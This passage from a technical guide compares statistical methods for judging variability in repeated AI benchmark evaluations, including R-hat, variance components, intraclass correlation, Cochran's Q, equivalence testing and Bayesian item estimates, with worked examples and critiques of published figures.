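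Split R-hat checks for a change at only one date, the midpoint. For the fall after day 18, it is about 1.00, while the change-point test finds a difference of more than five standard errors. A single change-point describes a temporary fault poorly, so the evaluator should also allow for two, the start and the repair. Shuffling the days is valid only if they are independent, and it can give false alarms when good and bad days cluster.

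An evaluator with dated scores from a hosted model can therefore detect drift better with a plot and either a control chart or a change-point test than with split R-hat.

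## Other statistics for repeated evaluations, compared with R-hat

R-hat is a ratio and has no unit, but evaluators usually want an answer in percentage points, such as how far the average score could be from its true value or whether two machines' scores differ by more than 2 points. Evaluators can get such answers directly from several other statistics, most of which can be computed from the same table of items and runs.

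### The standard error of the average score

Suppose a system attempts each of n items T times. Let σ_b² be the variance between the items' true chances of success, and σ_w² the average variance between repeated attempts at the same item. The standard error of the average score, in the form that Zhou and colleagues use, is

standard error = √( σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT) ).

This assumes that the items are a random sample of similar items and that attempts at the same item are independent. If the evaluator cares only about these n items, the first term drops out.

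In an invented example, a model answers 500 items with each of eight sampling seeds. The average score is 50%, and the intraclass correlation is 0.6 with items as the groups. A single result has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.15 (60%) is between items and 0.10 is between attempts at the same item. The item part of the standard error is √(0.15/500), or 1.7 percentage points, and the seed part is √(0.10/4,000), or 0.5 points. The two parts combine as squares, so the total standard error is 1.8 points.

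The 95% interval is therefore about ±1 point for these 500 items, but about ±3.5 points for new items of the same kind. The eight scores would agree closely, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points and an item-level R-hat of about 0.9994, but this agreement does not measure the error for new items. Using more than eight seeds would hardly reduce that error. The interval is ±4.4 points with one seed, ±3.5 with eight and ±3.4 with an unlimited number. Using the same 4,000 attempts on 1,000 items with four seeds would give ±2.6.

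Treating all 4,000 attempts as independent gives an interval of ±1.5 points, which is too narrow for estimating the score on new items and too wide for estimating the score on these items. Zhou and colleagues found that, for the typical model, this kind of interval was wrong by a factor of about two in both cases.

They also calculate that, compared with a single run, unlimited runs would reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + σ_w²/σ_b². The median factor was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the typical model, and by at most 23% for any model. New items may be expensive, though, because someone has to write and check them. If a new item costs c_p and an attempt costs c_g, the best number of runs is √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_g)). In the 500-item example, eight seeds would be best only if a new item cost about 96 times as much as an attempt.

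A better reason to repeat a run is to measure the two variances, which is impossible with one attempt per item. Two or three runs are often enough. With that many runs on half of their problems, Zhou and colleagues predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

### Intraclass correlation with items as the groups

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting an intraclass correlation next to every accuracy score. They tested models on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. Most models attempted every question 64 times. The formula is

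ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

with questions as the groups. A high value means that the system tends to solve the same questions each time, which is good for repeatability. With seeds as the groups, a high value would be bad, because it would mean that the seed has a large effect on the result.

On GAIA, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across difficulty levels and two models, both with web search. On FRAMES, the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.50 to 0.71, but the results table goes up to 0.735. The last column below is a new calculation from the published GAIA figures:

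| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between attempts at the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |

GPT-5's level 3 results varied more between attempts than GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from them that GPT-5 is much more consistent. GPT-5's score on the 26 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from run to run, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the lower correlation because it fails almost every question, so its results differ little between questions.

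They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation improves too. On FRAMES, accuracy rose from 63.5% with GPT-4o to 77.3% with GPT-5, both using search, while the correlation fell from 0.735 to 0.496. With 64 attempts per question, each average has a seed error of about half a point, so luck in sampling cannot explain the gain on these 50 questions. The correlation is a poor test of whether an improvement is real, though it is useful for planning an evaluation.

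The paper gives two conflicting formulas for the standard error. The simple one treats all attempts as independent, which for GPT-5 on level 3 gives √(0.442 × 0.558/1,664), or 1.2 points. The paper's variance decomposition, which Zhou and colleagues use, gives 7.9 points. The published interval of 28.1% to 60.4% is consistent with the larger figure, so the error is in the simple formula, not the results table.

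The number of attempts also affects the estimated correlation. For GPT-4o on level 3, it fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall is due to bias. The paper estimates σ_b² from the variance of the question averages, which also contains noise of σ_w²/T. With the published variances, this bias alone would produce correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.35 for two, four and eight attempts. The reported values were 0.43, 0.38 and 0.34. The paper recommends at least 32 attempts for such tasks because its estimate settles only then. Zhou and colleagues subtract the extra noise, so they can estimate the correlation from far fewer attempts.

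### How many runs it takes to compare configurations

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), the groups are configurations of a coding agent. The agent had to find and use specialised scientific models, for example to estimate how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the language model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks.

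Across the three tasks where the specialised model was better than the agent's own language model, differences between configurations explained 39% of the variance in the scores of completed runs. This rose to 46% after the researchers excluded runs that scored little better than a trivial answer. The rest was variation between runs of the same configuration. If ICC is the share that lies between configurations, the reliability of an average over n runs is

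reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

Reaching the common target of 0.8 takes 4.7 runs per configuration if poor runs are excluded and 6.2 if they are kept. Excluding them makes the agent look steadier than a user would find it, so 6.2 is the safer number. The formula also counts only finished runs. About 76% of runs finished on these three tasks, so an evaluator who needs five scores should expect to start six or seven runs.

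If the scores are normally distributed, averages with a reliability of 0.8 still put two randomly chosen configurations in the wrong order 15% of the time, compared with 26% for single runs with an ICC of 0.46. Ordering two similar configurations this reliably would take more runs.

The fourth task, multiple-choice questions about astronomy, would need 54 runs to reach 0.8 with the exclusions. Almost every run used the same weak specialised model, so the configurations had nearly the same true score. An evaluator who only wanted to know that score would need far fewer runs.

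Another version of the intraclass correlation is unaffected by shifts that change every score in a run equally. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, uses this "consistency" version to compare three complete runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the third run had scored 10 points lower on every task, the consistency correlation would not have changed. A high consistency correlation therefore cannot replace R-hat, which compares the runs' averages.

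### Variance components for prompts, judges and days

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends the standard error to any number of conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes the method's two steps. The evaluator first estimates a variance for each condition and for each interaction between conditions, then uses these estimates to predict the precision of a planned evaluation.

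Suppose several systems answer n_i items and n_j judges grade the answers. The error variance that matters for ranking the systems is

σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i × n_j).

The first term covers systems that do unusually well on particular items, and the second covers judges that are unusually generous to particular systems. The third covers combinations of system, item and judge, along with random noise. *Reliability* estimates such components from an analysis of variance. For instance, to estimate the variance between items, it subtracts the mean square for the remainder from the mean square for items and divides the result by the number of systems.

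Which components matter depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, separates relative from absolute error. A prompt that lowers every score by 3 points adds to the absolute error but does not affect the ranking.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks with AI judges. It points out that adding items cannot reduce the σ²_sj/n_j term. It also runs each combination of system, item and judge three times, because a single run cannot separate random noise from the interaction between the three.

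Repeating runs with new seeds may be the least useful way to spend an evaluation budget. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied three AI judges on 141 prompt-and-answer pairs from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreement about particular items for another 16.7%. Noise between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduced the error by a further 5%.

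On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between items were the largest source of variance. Messing compared a plan that asked every question three times with one that used the variance components to choose among new items, new prompts and repetitions. For the same budget, the first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the second's.

Messing treats items and prompts as random samples but judges as deliberately chosen, which is reasonable if the evaluator will keep using the same judges. The model assumes independent random effects and has no term for days. An evaluator could add one, but a gradual decline would violate the independence assumption because each day's results would resemble those of the day before. The evaluator would still need a plot or control chart to check for a decline.

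### Cochran's Q test for several runs on the same items

The standard error does not test whether the runs differ by more than chance. For two runs, McNemar's test does this by counting only the items on which they disagree. Cochran's Q test extends the idea to any number of runs. Let k be the number of runs, G_j the number of items that run j solved, Ḡ the average of these totals, and L_i the number of runs that solved item i. Then

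Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(G_j − Ḡ)² / Σ L_i(k − L_i).

If the seeds have no true effect, Q averages k − 1 and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The test assumes that items are independent, but they can differ in difficulty. Items that every run solved or every run failed add nothing to the denominator.

With the eight seeds of the 500-item example, Q should be around 7, and values above 14.1 are significant at the 5% level. Q reaches 14.1 when the eight scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, whereas item-level R-hat reaches 1.01 only at about 7 points. Q is more sensitive because it removes differences in item difficulty and tests for any effect, however small. With 50,000 items, a standard deviation of 0.2 points would be significant.

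Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, and the results varied about as much as they would if the attempts were independent. Q for these runs would be roughly 10 to 12, below the 5% critical value of 16.9.

Another statistic, also called Cochran's Q, combines estimates from separate studies, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses it to check whether the effect of punishment on cooperation depends on the design of the experiment. It would suit a comparison of runs on separate sets of items. When runs share items, the usual binomial standard error of each run includes variation in item difficulty that is shared by all the runs, so Q is too low. In the 500-item example, Q would average 2.8 instead of 7 and could easily miss a real seed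 effect.

### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant Q does not show that the runs are equivalent, because the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. *DERELAB* makes this mistake when it concludes from non-significant tests that its seeds produce "statistically equivalent datasets".

An equivalence test requires the evaluator to choose a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference,

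d ± 1.645 × SE,

where d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The formula assumes that the difference is approximately normal and that its standard error is well known. With few runs, a t distribution gives a slightly wider interval.

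Suppose two machines each run the 500 items with eight seeds, and the margin is 2 points. On these items, each machine's average has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.71 points. The machines pass if their averages differ by less than 0.84 points. With only one run each, the interval would extend 3.3 points either way, and even identical scores would fail. If the machines are truly equal, nine runs on each give an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 1 point, the same chance would require 35 runs on each.

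An equivalence test fails when there is too little data, which is an important advantage over item-level R-hat. Even the steadiest scores in *DERELAB* have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two test sets could pass only if the margin were above about 5.6 points.

For training seeds, the margin can apply to the standard deviation between seeds. Suppose eight trained models take the 500-item test once each and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the seed effects are normally distributed, the 95% upper limit for the true standard deviation is 2.7 points. Removing the sampling noise of 1.4 points leaves an upper limit of 2.3 points for the training seeds. The training method would therefore pass if the margin were 3 points but not if it were 2.

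### Bayesian estimates from repeated attempts

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@𝑘*, estimate a probability distribution for each item's chance of success. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the system solves an item r times in T attempts, the estimate and its variance are

estimate = (r + 1)/(T + 2)

variance = (r + 1)(T − r + 1) / ((T + 2)²(T + 3)).

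The overall score is the average of the estimates. Its variance is the sum of the questions' variances divided by the square of the number of questions. The method assumes independent attempts and covers only the uncertainty about the questions in the test. It also extends to answers with more than two possible grades.

This works well for items with no observed variation. If a system solves an item in all five attempts, the 95% interval for its chance of success is 54% to 99.6%. R-hat would be undefined for that item.

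The estimate of the overall score is less satisfactory because the prior pulls every item towards 50%. With eight attempts per item, a system that solves 90% of its attempts gets an estimated score of only 82%. Uniform priors on 500 independent items imply an average score of 50% with a standard deviation of just 1.3 points, even though each prior is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Hariri and colleagues prove that these estimates rank systems in the same order as ordinary averages when every system has the same number of attempts. They also give a factor for converting the uncertainty to that of the ordinary average, so an evaluator can report the average with the converted error. In the 500-item example this error is about 0.64 points, slightly more than the 0.5 from the variance formula.

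Results from an older version of a system can replace the uniform prior. In simulations with eight invented models, a few old results per item improved the ranking when there were few new attempts, but too many old results made it worse once there were more new attempts. If the evaluator is trying to detect a change between the versions, this prior would partly hide it.

### A design that crosses seeds, days and prompts

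An evaluator can measure several sources of variation together by running every combination of them on the same items. A pilot might use 100 items, four prompts and 14 days, with two sampling seeds for each prompt every day. That makes 112 runs, or 11,200 attempts. If the claim is about a training method, the evaluator would also run several separately trained models in every combination.

Leaving out interactions, the variance of the average score is

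σ²_item/n_item + σ²_prompt/n_prompt + σ²_day/n_day + σ²_noise/(number of attempts).

Variation between sampling seeds is part of the noise. Some prompts may help on certain items and hurt on others. This adds an item-prompt interaction term, divided by n_item × n_prompt. The repeated runs let the evaluator estimate this term separately from the noise.

The pilot results then show how to use the rest of the budget. Suppose that in the 500-item example, the standard deviation between prompts is 2 points and days do not matter. Eight runs with one prompt give an interval of ±5.3 points for new items and new prompts. Two runs with each of four prompts, also eight in total, give ±4.0 points. But four prompts are too few to estimate precisely how much prompts differ. An estimated standard deviation of 2 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 7.5 points.

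R-hat could be a quick screen before the full analysis and would need no extra runs. Each prompt would be a chain, and the average of its two runs on each day would be a draw. With four chains of 14 draws, a cut-off of 1.1 gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. Splitting each chain compares the first week with the second but raises the false alarm rate to about 3%. If split R-hat is high but plain R-hat is near 1, the evaluator should look for a change between the weeks. If plain R-hat is high, the prompts probably differ.

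The screen can miss a difference between prompts when the service varies from day to day. On 100 items with the same accuracy and correlation as before, plain R-hat typically reaches 1.1 when the prompts' true averages have a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the service's daily average also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the prompts have to differ by almost twice as much to reach 1.1, because R-hat counts the daily changes as variation within each chain. An analysis of variance with a separate term for days removes the daily changes before comparing the prompts.
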